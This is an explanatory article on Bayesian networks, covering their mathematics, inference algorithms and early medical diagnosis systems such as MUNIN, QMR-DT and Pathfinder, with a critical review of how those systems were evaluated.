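# Bayesian networks in high-stakes decisions: from medical diagnosis to safety and threat assessment

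## What is a Bayesian network and what does it calculate?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, together with a set of probability tables. A computer can use the diagram and tables to calculate how evidence about some of the quantities should change belief about the rest. Researchers in artificial intelligence and statistics developed the method during the 1980s. Its first big uses were in medicine and fault diagnosis, and it later spread to air traffic, railway safety and threat assessment. Older names for it include belief network, Bayesian belief net and causal probabilistic network.

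The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name "Bayesian network" in 1985. Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, gives Pearl's reasons for it: the probabilities often come from subjective judgement, the calculation uses Bayes' rule to revise a probability given evidence, and the reasoning can run from causes to effects or from effects to causes. Despite the name, people can estimate the probabilities from data without using Bayesian statistics.

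### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in the diagram stands for a quantity with a set of possible states, such as a disease that is present or absent, or a valve that is open, shut or stuck. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y, and Y a child of X. It usually means that the model's builder thinks X influences Y directly. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node, so the diagram is called a directed acyclic graph. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a prior, which is the probability of each state before any evidence comes in.

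Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have condition A and 10% have condition B, independently of each other. Only these two conditions can cause a certain symptom. A causes it with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5. The network has three nodes, with arrows from A and B to the symptom. A and B require one probability each. The symptom requires four, one for each combination of A and B, and three of them are already given: 0.9 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone, and 0 with neither.

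The fourth number, for patients who have both conditions, takes an assumption. The usual one is noisy-OR, which supposes that each cause acts independently, so that the symptom stays away only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Here both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which leaves 0.95 for the symptom. With any number of causes present, whose separate strengths are p1, p2 and so on up to pk, the rule is

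P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pk).

Noisy-OR softens the OR gate of a fault tree, the engineer's diagram of how component failures combine. Any single input to an OR gate is certain to trigger the output, but with noisy-OR it may not. Noisy-OR also requires far fewer numbers than a full table when a node has many parents. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a network for internal medicine in which as many as 80 diseases can be parents of one symptom. A full table for 80 yes/no diseases would have 2^80 rows, about a million billion billion, while noisy-OR needs 80 numbers. However, causes do not always act independently, as noisy-OR assumes. If one condition blocks another's route to the symptom, the rule gives a wrong answer for patients with both, however carefully the experts judged the separate strengths.

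### How small tables make a large model

A few local tables can model the whole situation because of conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one gives no information about the other. In a Bayesian network, each node is independent of everything except its descendants, given its parents. Spiegelhalter and colleagues worked with the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London to build CHILD, a 20-node network for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies. In CHILD, a doctor who knows the state of the lung tissue and the blood flow through the lungs can learn nothing more about the chest X-ray from any other node except the X-ray report.

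The mathematics is short. The chain rule of probability holds for any set of quantities in any order:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1).

That saves nothing by itself, since the last factor depends on every other quantity. But if the order puts parents before their children, the independence rule allows each factor to drop everything except the parents, and the result is the factorisation that defines a Bayesian network:

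P(x1, …, xn) = product over all i of P(xi | parents of xi).

For the clinic, this gives P(A, B, symptom) = P(A) × P(B) × P(symptom | A, B). The probability that a patient has both conditions and the symptom is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.00095.

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, stressed that Bayesian networks also keep an expert's probabilities consistent. Experts who give probabilities for three quantities pair by pair will normally contradict themselves, because the three pairs must satisfy a relationship that is far from obvious. Tables that each describe one node given its parents cannot conflict, because any probabilities entered in them define exactly one joint distribution. Experts can therefore fill in each table without thinking about the rest of the network.

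A Bayesian network also needs far fewer numbers than a full probability table. Twenty yes/no variables have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of states, so a full table needs 1,048,575 separate probabilities (the last follows because they sum to one). If no node has more than three parents, each node needs at most 2^3 = 8 numbers, so the network needs at most 160. The exact maximum is 143, because the first three nodes in the order cannot have three parents. The medical network CHILD also has 20 nodes, some with more than two states. These give over a billion combinations, but the model needs only 230 numbers.

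An alternative to using a network is to search the records for past patients who match the new one and count how many had the disease, as the statistician A. R. Thatcher proposed in the published *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988). With plenty of records and common diseases, this is hard to improve on. But 10,000 records from the clinic above would contain only about 500 patients with both the symptom and B, of whom nine or ten would have A, and each further finding shrinks the matching group. With a network, one can estimate each small table from all the records relevant to it, or ask an expert where there are none, but the calculation then relies on independence assumptions that may be false.

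### Prediction, diagnosis and explaining away

In a group of 100,000 patients with exactly the proportions of the example, the factorisation gives these counts.

| Condition A | Condition B | Patients | Patients with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 100 | 95 |
| present | absent | 900 | 810 |
| absent | present | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| absent | absent | 89,100 | 0 |
| | Total | 100,000 | 5,855 |

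Prediction follows the direction of the arrows. If the doctor knows nothing about a patient, the chance of the symptom is 5.9%. If the patient has A, the chance is 90.5%, slightly above the 90% for A alone because some patients with A also have B.

Diagnosis works in the other direction, from symptom to cause. Of the 5,855 patients with the symptom, 905 have A, so seeing the symptom raises the probability of A from 1% to about 15.5%. It raises the probability of B from 10% to about 86%. B is more probable even though A is a much stronger cause of the symptom, because B is ten times as common.

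Now suppose a test shows that the patient has B. Only 95 of the 5,045 patients with both B and the symptom have A, so the probability of A drops from 15.5% to about 1.9%, close to its value before the symptom was known. This effect is called "explaining away". A and B are independent in the population and become dependent only among patients known to have the symptom. Pearl illustrates the effect with a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. On the drive home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm, so a burglary becomes less likely. If he had heard the news before the call, it would not have changed the probability of a burglary.

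Pearl turned this into a general test, now known as d-separation, for telling from the diagram which variables are independent. Knowing a node's state blocks a path through it if the path follows the arrows through the node, or if the node is a common cause of its two neighbours. Where two arrows meet head to head, as at the symptom, the path is blocked until someone observes that node or one of its descendants. A nurse's note of the symptom is such a descendant, so even an unreliable note would make A and B dependent.

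Explaining away is also sensitive to causes that the modeller left out. If the test shows that B is absent, A becomes certain, because the example allows no other cause. If we add a 1% chance that something other than A or B produces the symptom, the probability of A in that patient falls from 100% to about 48%.

### Why calculation was the obstacle

A doctor could do these calculations by hand for three nodes, but twenty nodes require far more computation. Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculate that, to find the probability of each disease in CHILD from two findings, a naive program would have to work out the probabilities of more than a billion combinations, then add up about 11 million of them for each disease. Many AI researchers in the early 1980s avoided probability altogether because of this kind of computational burden and invented other ways of scoring uncertainty. Haddawy (1999),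 in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, recalls that the first Uncertainty in AI workshop, in 1985, came about largely because mainstream AI researchers considered probability impractical.

Pearl used the diagram to organise the calculation, so that each node is updated using only messages from its neighbours. *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* applied this scheme to hierarchies, and the 1986 paper extended it to any network with at most one path between any two nodes. A message from a parent carries the probabilities of the parent's states, given the evidence on the parent's side of the arrow. A message from a child carries the probability of the evidence on the child's side, for each state of the receiving node. Multiplying the support from parents by the support from children, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the node's updated belief.

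In the clinic, the symptom node first receives B's probabilities, 0.1 for present and 0.9 for absent. It combines them with its own table and sends A two numbers: the probability of the symptom if A is present, 0.905, and if A is absent, 0.05. Multiplying these by A's prior probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99, gives 0.00905 and 0.0495, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 15.5%. When the test confirms B, B's message changes to 1 and 0, the message to A becomes 0.95 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives A a probability of 1.9%. The message to A never includes anything that came from A, because the same evidence would then be counted twice. On a network of this kind, the updating takes a number of steps proportional to the longest path, and the answers are exact.

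In real problems, variables are usually connected by more than one path. Suppose that age affects the risk of both A and B. Two paths then lead from age to the symptom, forming a loop, and Pearl warned that messages could circulate around such a loop indefinitely without settling on the correct answer. One of his remedies was to fix the age, do the calculation once for each age group and take a weighted average of the results. This works well enough for a few loops, but the number of repetitions can grow exponentially with the number of nodes that have to be fixed.

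In *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, the statisticians Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) introduced the method that changed practice. It converts the network into a tree of overlapping clusters. First the program links any two parents that share a child and drops the arrowheads. Next it adds links until every ring of four or more nodes has a link across it. The groups in which every node is linked to every other become the clusters, which the program arranges in a tree and passes messages between. With age in the clinic model, there are two clusters, one containing age, A and B, the other A, B and the symptom. Messages between them pass through a small table for the pair A and B, and the loop is gone. The conversion can be slow, but a program does it once per network and reuses the result for every patient. Pearl's textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent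 Systems* appeared the same year, and programs such as HUGIN soon let people use the cluster method without writing the algorithm themselves.

Even with clustering, the amount of computation depends on the largest cluster, and a cluster of 20 yes/no nodes needs a table of about a million entries. *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* notes that Gregory Cooper proved exact calculation to be NP-hard for networks in general. Every known exact method takes exponentially long on the worst networks. The difficulty depends more on how tangled a network is than on its size. This tangling is measured by treewidth, which is low for a network that resembles a tree and grows as the connections multiply. Darwiche reports successful calculations on networks with thousands of variables, some of high treewidth, where newer algorithms exploit zeros, ones and other regularities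 in the tables. Where the tables lack such regularities, programs use approximations, such as random sampling.

The cluster method removes arithmetic errors, but it can't detect wrong numbers in the probability tables, so an exact calculation can still give a wrong answer. In the 1988 discussion, the statistician Frank Critchley worried that unreliable inputs would come out looking precise: "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?" He counted 1,161 independent numbers behind a modest 25-node network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disease.

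### Adding decisions and time

To decide on treatment, a doctor has to consider how harmful each outcome would be as well as how probable it is. An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network, one for decisions and one for the value of outcomes, and a program then looks for the choice with the best expected value. Suppose untreated A does 100 units of harm, and treatment prevents all of it but does 5 units of harm to anyone who receives it. If the doctor knows only that the patient has the symptom, the expected harm without treatment is 15.5, so treatment is the better choice. If the doctor also knows that B is present, the expected harm without treatment falls to 1.9, so treatment would do more harm than good.

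The same diagram can also be used to calculate the value of testing for B. If the doctor knows the test result, she treats only the 14% of symptomatic patients who don't have B, and the expected harm per patient falls from 5 units to about 2.3. The test is worth doing as long as it causes the patient less than about 2.7 units of harm.

Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, a decade before Bayesian networks were named. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, argues that the early version had only a mild effect on automated reasoning because it lacked formal foundations for tasks such as reading independence from the diagram and calculating efficiently. Cooper connected the two lines of work in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, which showed how algorithms written for Bayesian networks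 can also solve influence diagrams.

A dynamic Bayesian network represents change over time by repeating the same small network for each time step, such as an hour or a day, with arrows from one copy to the next. In the simplest version, the hidden Markov model, each time step has a hidden state, such as a pump's true condition, and a visible reading that depends on it. Each hidden state influences the next. Given the present hidden state, past and future are independent, so a program can update its estimate with each new reading without going back over the whole history. Repeating the network also allows it to represent feedback, even though arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. If wear causes vibration and vibration causes wear, an arrow can run from today's wear to today's vibration, and another from today's vibration to tomorrow's wear.

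### When the arrows have to be causal

The factorisation does not require arrows to run from cause to effect. The clinic network could instead have an arrow from the symptom to B and arrows from both to A, and with suitable tables it would give the same answer to every question so far. However, it would need seven numbers, while the causal version needs six, or four with noisy-OR. The gap grows quickly as causes are added. Pearl's example is a detector that goes off if any of several tossed coins lands heads. With the coins as parents, each coin needs only one arrow, to the detector, but if the detector comes first in the order, every node ends up connected to every other.

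Experts also find probability tables easier to fill in when the arrows run from cause to effect, and they mostly draw them that way, but the direction is not always obvious. The CHILD team first drew an arrow from a baby's age on arrival at hospital to the disease, because different diseases are common at different ages. After discussion, they reversed the arrow and made age also depend on how sick the baby was, to reflect when distant doctors decide to refer a case.

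The direction of the arrows matters when the question is about changing something. Suppose a drug produces the symptom in everyone who takes it. Seeing the symptom in an untreated patient raises the probability of A from 1% to 15.5%, but if a doctor causes the symptom with the drug, the probability stays at 1%. The causal network gives the correct result once the drug is added as another parent of the symptom. Adding the drug to the reversed network in the same way gives a wrong result, because the arrows run from the symptom to A and B, so a symptom caused by the drug would appear to change the chance of disease. Darwiche illustrates this with someone who tampers with a burglar alarm, and concludes that only causal networks can update probabilities for interventions as well as observations. A doctor working back from findings to a disease can therefore use any network that gives the right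 probabilities, but an engineer who wants to know how many collisions a new warning system would prevent needs one whose arrows represent causes correctly.

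## Why was medical diagnosis the first major use?

Researchers had been using computers to calculate the probabilities of diseases since the early 1960s, and they built the first large Bayesian networks mostly to fix the problems with those programs. Medicine also had plenty of uncertain evidence, experts who could estimate the probabilities, and patients whose diagnoses were eventually confirmed. These all helped, although the confirmed cases helped less than one might expect.

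### The programs that came before

In 1959 Ledley and Lusted proposed a simple way to apply Bayes' rule to diagnosis, now called the naive Bayes model. It assumes that the patient has exactly one disease from a list, and that the findings are independent given that disease. The model multiplies the prior of each disease by the probability of each observed finding given that disease, then rescales the results to sum to one. As a network, it has one node for the disease, with an arrow to every finding.

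F. T. de Dombal and colleagues used this model in 1972 to diagnose acute abdominal pain. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that most programs of this kind did well in tests, and that some, including de Dombal's, were more accurate than experienced physicians. But the programs covered only small sets of diseases, and critics expected the independence assumption to reduce accuracy more as the number of diseases grew.

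Suppose a disease has a prior of 10%, and a finding is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The finding raises the probability of the disease to about 31%. If a second finding always accompanies the first, it adds no information, but naive Bayes treats it as independent and multiplies the odds by four again, which gives 64%. A third such finding raises the result to 88%. In practice, one group of investigators found that their program became less accurate as they added findings, and they traced the loss to findings that were not independent.

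Criticism like this led researchers in the early 1970s to look for alternatives to probability. The best known is the certainty factor, which Shortliffe and Buchanan designed for MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating blood infections and meningitis. MYCIN consisted of if–then rules, and an expert gave each rule a number between −1 and 1 to show how much its "if" part should change belief in its "then" part. When two rules with positive factors a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as a + b − ab.

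MYCIN's method turned out to be much the same calculation as naive Bayes, on a different scale. Heckerman and colleagues explain that a positive certainty factor can be read as 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the finding is with the disease than without it. The finding in the example has a likelihood ratio of 4, so its certainty factor is 0.75. Two such findings combine to 0.9375, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, or 4 × 4. MYCIN's method would therefore count the duplicate finding twice, as naive Bayes does. It also requires findings to be independent among patients who don't have the disease, which is a stronger assumption when there are more than two possible diseases.

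Certainty factors had a further problem, because a rule applies in the same way whatever else the doctor knows. A rule might treat peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, as evidence of appendicitis. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely, and that would account for the peritonitis. The bleeding therefore makes peritonitis more probable and appendicitis less probable, but the rule can only raise the probability of appendicitis. A Bayesian network correctly lowers it because another condition could explain the peritonitis, a pattern of reasoning called explaining away.

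### What medicine had to offer

Diagnosis involved uncertain evidence. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases, expert pathologists changed the general pathologists' diagnosis in as many as 65% of cases of certain diseases. Doctors also had too much to remember. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls concluding, as head of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970, that internal medicine had become too large for any one person to know. He also noticed that busy doctors often failed to consider an unusual disease even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. A computer would at least check every disease on its list. But engineers also faced uncertain evidence, so that can't be the whole explanation.

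Medicine's more distinctive advantage was its experts. Physicians prefer to estimate how likely a finding is given a disease, which is what the tables of a causal network require. This makes sense because how often pneumonia causes a fever is fairly stable, while the share of feverish patients who have pneumonia depends on what other illnesses are going around. MYCIN's rules required experts to judge in the harder direction, from finding to disease.

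Confirmed cases played a smaller part. Programs like de Dombal's needed few probabilities and could learn them from patient records, but the large networks needed far more than any hospital could supply. Some of the probabilities in Pathfinder, the lymph-node network described below, are around one in a million. Experts supplied most of the links between diseases and findings, though hospital statistics provided base rates for some models, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how a program can keep revising its probability tables as cases come in. The test sets were also small, with 53 cases for Pathfinder, 30 for MUNIN and 23 for QMR-DT. In many of these cases, the "correct" answer was a specialist's opinion.

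Medical researchers were already in the habit of testing diagnostic programs. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, by Rogers, Ryack and Mobller (December 1978), reviewed existing work on how accuracy depended on the algorithm, the source of the data and the number of diseases. Researchers could compare a new method with doctors and with older programs on the same patients.

Medical diagnosis also had the right researchers and funding. Heckerman, Horvitz and Cooper all worked at Stanford on both the mathematics of Bayesian networks and medical programs, and the National Cancer Institute and the National Library of Medicine funded Pathfinder. This probably matters as much as anything about the nature of diagnosis.

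### MUNIN and the HUGIN software

Researchers in Denmark began work on MUNIN in the mid-1980s with European funding. It was meant to help doctors interpret electromyography, a set of tests that record electrical signals from muscles and nerves. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the aim was to build an assistant for every stage of the examination, including planning the tests and writing the report.

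In *MUNIN*, Andreassen, Woldbye and colleagues (1987) presented their network as evidence that probabilistic calculation was realistic at a useful size, which many AI researchers still doubted. Each node could have many states to represent different grades of a condition. They generated many of the network's probabilities from models of how each disease affects nerve and muscle, to avoid estimating thousands one by one. They also included a check for patients whose findings the network did not cover.

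The same project produced general-purpose software. *HUGIN* (Andersen, 1989) describes a "shell", a program with no medical content into which users enter their own networks. The program uses the cluster method, and the paper's worked example is MUNIN. HUGIN soon went on sale, and researchers developing a competing approach around then knew of no other commercial tool for building Bayesian networks. Having a ready-made program did a lot to spread the use of Bayesian networks beyond medicine.

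Patients with several diseases at once were harder to diagnose. *A heuristic method for diagnosing multiple diseases in complex medical domains* (Olesen and Andreassen, 1996) describes a method that splits the network into smaller parts and works up to larger combinations, keeping only the diagnoses that still look plausible. Olesen and Andreassen used it to diagnose a patient with three diseases.

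In *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN*, Rosenfalck, Andersen and colleagues (1996) tested MUNIN on 30 cases from seven experienced specialists, whom they had asked for a wide range of disorders. For 11 cases, the specialists made their own diagnoses, tried to agree on a joint one and then rated MUNIN's answer. There wasn't time to do this for the other 19, so the team compared MUNIN's diagnosis with that of the specialist who had sent the case. The specialists concluded that MUNIN "performed at the same level as an experienced neurophysiologist" and were impressed by how it dealt with conflicting findings.

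That is a good result, but it measures agreement with specialists, and in 19 cases with only one specialist. If that specialist was wrong, a correct answer from MUNIN would have lowered its score. The panel also supplied the cases and judged the answers, so the evaluation was not independent.

In 2001 the team published a revised network that divided a broad category of nerve disease into separate diagnoses, described more flexibly where in the body findings appear, and linked carpal tunnel syndrome in the left and right hands. On 30 cases, it detected 94% of the diseases that were present (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 94% of those that were absent (its specificity).

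With so few patients, this result is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 80% to 98%. The earlier test also used 30 cases, and if the team reused the same patients, the improvement may partly reflect fixes made with those patients in mind. Neither figure accounts for base rates. If 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease, only about a quarter of the positive results from a test with 94% sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

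### QMR-DT: one network for internal medicine

QMR-DT had a much broader scope. It was based on INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh program that grew out of Myers's concerns, and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which together took more than 20 person-years of work. Both programs ranked diseases using scores with no explicit basis in probability. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) turned INTERNIST-1's contents into a Bayesian network.

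The QMR-DT network has two layers, one of 534 diseases and one of 4,040 findings. It has 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings, so an average finding has about ten possible causes. Unlike a naive Bayes program, QMR-DT allows a patient to have any number of diseases. Noisy-OR keeps this manageable by requiring only one number per arrow.

The team derived the network's 40,740 probabilities from INTERNIST-1's existing grades instead of asking experts for each one. These grades rated how often each disease produced each finding on a scale from 1 to 5. One of INTERNIST-1's main developers gave a range of probabilities for each grade, and the team used the midpoints, so every arrow in the network has one of five values: 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.985.

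The priors came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The most common diseases, such as asthma and diabetes, got a prior of 2%, and the rarest got 0.002%. But the records used a different list of disease names, and only about 60% of the names matched closely. Hospital patients are also sicker than people who visit an ordinary doctor.

As the clinic example showed, leaving out a possible cause can badly distort a diagnosis. QMR-DT deals with this by giving each finding a "leak", the probability that it appears without any of the listed diseases:

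P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pk).

The largest leak, 0.153, is for a fast heartbeat, which many people have for harmless reasons. If a patient has one disease that causes a fast heartbeat half the time, the total probability of a fast heartbeat is 1 − 0.847 × 0.5, or about 58%. Without leaks, a single finding that the suspected diseases could not explain would reduce their probability to zero.

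The leak probabilities were based on little data. INTERNIST-1 scored each finding by how strongly it needed an explanation. For a sample of 44 findings, one member of the team estimated how often a significant disease was responsible, and the team fitted a straight line relating these estimates to the scores. The line accounted for 41% of the variation, and the team used it to calculate leak probabilities for all 4,040 findings.

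Shwe and colleagues acknowledged that some of their network's assumptions were false. The network treats heart failure as independent of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that often leads to it. It treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack. It also has no grades of severity, so a sign of severe cirrhosis can't make other signs of severe cirrhosis more likely. They planned to start with a simple network, see how well it performed, and then correct whichever assumptions did the most harm.

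*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, by Middleton, Shwe and colleagues, reports the first test of QMR-DT, which used teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. They started with 62 cases and dropped 21 because QMR or INTERNIST-1 did not include the disease, and three because the patient had more than one disease. They used 15 of the remaining cases during development and 23 for the evaluation. QMR-DT ranked the correct disease about as high as QMR did, with no statistically significant difference, though a sample of 23 could have revealed only a large one.

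QMR took 5 to 20 seconds per case. QMR-DT averaged 94 minutes because exact calculation was infeasible and the program had to use random sampling. A simpler version that assumed a single disease took three seconds and did slightly better, though again the difference was not significant. This was to be expected, since every test patient had only one disease. The main reason for building the bigger model was to handle patients with several diseases, which this test did not examine. On harder cases from hospital conferences, two runs of the sampling program often gave different results until the team improved the algorithm.

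The team also tried changing the model's probabilities. Giving every disease the same prior made no significant difference to the rankings, but giving every finding the same very small leak probability made them significantly worse. So the leak probabilities, which were the crudest estimates in the model, seem to have mattered more than the priors, which were based on national statistics, at least for these patients. Later researchers studied such errors more systematically.

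One test case with a known diagnosis exposed an error that nobody had noticed among the tens of thousands of numbers in QMR-DT. The patient was a man with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and the program gave the disease a probability of zero. The rounded hospital statistics listed 3,000 discharges for the disease in total and 3,000 for women, so the prior probability for men was zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The team corrected the number and ran the case again.

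### Pathfinder

The most revealing evaluation was of Pathfinder, which Heckerman, Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani began with colleagues in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California. It helps pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope, using over 130 features to distinguish more than 60 diseases. Mistakes can be deadly. For example, Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, can look like mononucleosis, which usually clears up by itself. Confusing the two could leave the cancer untreated until it is no longer curable, or put a patient with mononucleosis through needless chemotherapy.

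The team started with if–then rules, before it used probability or Bayesian networks. This first version annoyed Nathwani with irrelevant questions. The team also considered fuzzy logic, which is meant for vague terms, but found that experts disagreed about what the terms meant. One expert took "rare" cells of a certain type to mean one to five in a given area, while another took it to mean one to ten. Instead of using fuzzy logic, four specialists met and agreed on definitions.

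The team next used a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability in which evidence can support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among them. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988), the team then switched the program to naive Bayes without telling Nathwani. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

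A formal comparison confirmed his impression. Naive Bayes agreed with the expert more closely than either the Dempster–Shafer method or one related to certainty factors, although all three used the same expert estimates. This does not show that Dempster–Shafer theory is inferior in general. Heckerman describes the Dempster–Shafer version tested as the work of novices, himself included, and warns against extending the results beyond lymph nodes.

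### What a full network added

Two diseases rarely occupy the same part of the same lymph node, so it is reasonable to assume one disease at a time. But it is unreasonable to assume that all features are independent, because in certain diseases a pathologist who sees many follicles (round clusters of cells) should also expect damage to the channels between them. The team therefore built a second version, Pathfinder 2, with arrows between related features.

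The network contained 74,854 probabilities, compared with 16,620 in the naive version, but Nathwani had to assess only 13,736 of them. When a feature did not distinguish between the diseases in a group, the software let him give one answer for the whole group, and it filled in the other 61,118 numbers. Building time rose from about 48 hours to 85, and nearly all the extra time went into deciding which features depended on which. To make this easier, Heckerman had Nathwani draw small networks for telling similar diseases apart, and a program then merged them into one.

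*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist examined the slides and entered what she saw into both programs. Nathwani then rated each program's list of probabilities from 0 to 10, without knowing which program had produced it. The naive version averaged 7.99 and the full network 8.94, a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance.

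They then looked at the 15 cases where the ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. The full network was better in 12 of these, and the arrows between features had helped in eight of the 12. In five of those eight, the arrows had helped Nathwani give better estimates in the first place. In the other three, they had stopped the program from counting related evidence twice, which is the more obvious benefit.

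One feature was the colour of the material inside certain large cells. For the naive version, Nathwani had to estimate how often each disease produced each colour. But the colour depends on the kind of cell, so he was averaging over the kinds in his head. For the full network, he first estimated how often each kind of cell appears in a disease, then how often each kind has each colour. Suppose a disease produces one kind of cell in 70% of cases and another in 30%, and that 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second are dark. The program can calculate that the cells are dark in 69% of cases, while an expert guessing the total directly might be far from that figure. The improved estimate helps even if the user never reports the kind of cell.

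In two of the 12 cases, the improvement came from what Nathwani had learned since he built the first version, not from the network. He had said at first that a certain type of cell cluster never appears in most of the diseases. After an earlier test of the program contradicted this, he spent a year looking for the clusters in his daily work and revised his numbers. The full network did worse in three cases, one of them because someone had changed a probability from zero and forgotten to fill in the table that now depended on it.

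### Measuring the harm from a wrong diagnosis

To find out whether the difference between ratings of 8.94 and 7.99 matters to patients, Heckerman and Nathwani calculated the "inferential loss" for each case. This is how much worse off the patient would be, on average, if diagnosed using the program's probabilities rather than the best available ones. They measured it in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

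First they needed to know how bad each mistake would be. Nathwani imagined himself as the patient. For serious mistakes, he considered a magic pill that would put everything right but might kill him instantly, and stated the highest risk of death he would accept. For minor ones, he said how much he would pay to avoid them. His answers about small risks implied a price of $20 per micromort, so if he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, that counted as 5 micromorts. This took about 60 hours, on top of the time spent building the network.

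Suppose, using invented figures, that missing Hodgkin's disease causes 200,000 micromorts of harm and treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's causes 50,000. If the best estimate is a 10% chance of Hodgkin's, the expected harm is 20,000 micromorts for a diagnosis of mononucleosis and 45,000 for a diagnosis of Hodgkin's, so mononucleosis is the better choice. A program that puts the chance at 15% would make the same choice, so its inferential loss is zero even though its probability is wrong. A program that puts it at 30% would choose Hodgkin's, for an inferential loss of 25,000 micromorts.

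| | Naive version | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert assessed | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Building time | about 48 hours | about 85 hours |
| Expert's average rating (0–10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases where the best diagnosis matched the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average inferential loss | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

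Heckerman and Nathwani put the value of the better network at about $6,000 per patient, assuming $20 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). The extra work of building it, at a combined fee of $400 an hour, would pay for itself after three cases.

The twentyfold reduction in harm rests on very few patients. The loss was zero whenever the program's best diagnosis matched the gold standard, so the naive version's entire loss came from six cases. The published average and standard deviation imply that a single case contributed at least 47% of it. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.08, which is suggestive but weaker evidence than the ratings. The full network was probably better, but the size of the reduction could easily be different with another 53 patients.

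### Whose judgement was the gold standard?

The "best available probabilities" in this test were Nathwani's own estimates of how likely each disease was, based on the list of features that the other pathologist had reported. He had also supplied the probabilities in both programs and the estimates of how harmful each mistake would be. The test therefore shows how well Pathfinder reproduced its own expert's judgement, but not whether it diagnosed patients correctly.

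It also means that Pathfinder could not have beaten Nathwani. His loss was zero by definition, and any case where the program combined the evidence better than he did would have counted against it. Heckerman and Nathwani argue that, because the test could not detect such cases, a loss of only 16 micromorts is strong evidence that the program was at least as accurate as the expert. That seems too strong, because the program might have been better than Nathwani in some cases and worse in others. Only a comparison with the patients' actual diseases could show which was more accurate overall.

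The Pathfinder team had considered using the true diagnosis as the standard but saw two problems. Experts tend to recognise a disease at a glance and then report mostly the features that confirm it, which makes any program look good. Non-specialists miss or misread features, so even a perfect program would be working from bad information. In a separate study, the team did use the true diagnosis, and the non-specialist's errors completely hid the difference between the two versions of Pathfinder.

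The study compared two ways of combining evidence, so it made sense to remove errors in reading the slides. Those errors matter a great deal to a patient, though, because a better network may do no good if the pathologist misreads the slide. The pathologist in this test was not a beginner, since she had recently trained with Nathwani and knew most of the program's vocabulary.

The commercial version, Intellipath, partly addressed this. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by the early 1990s, with companion programs for breast, skin, bone and other tissues. It came with a videodisc of reference images, so users unsure about a feature could see typical and unusual examples. The full network became part of the system only later, and the team then planned trials to test whether pathologists did better with it.

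## Why did fault diagnosis follow so soon?

A mechanic diagnosing a car that won't start has much the same problem as a doctor. The cause is hidden, several causes can produce the same symptom, and tests take time and money. A Bayesian network for a car therefore looks a lot like one for a patient, with arrows from causes to symptoms, and the same algorithms work on both.

Fault diagnosis followed soon after medical diagnosis partly because some of the same researchers applied the method they already had to a new subject. Horvitz and Heckerman, who had worked on the lymph-node program Pathfinder, were both at Microsoft Research by the mid-1990s. Horvitz was working with NASA on the space shuttle's engines, and Heckerman on printers, copiers and cars. Machines also have some advantages over patients as subjects for diagnosis.

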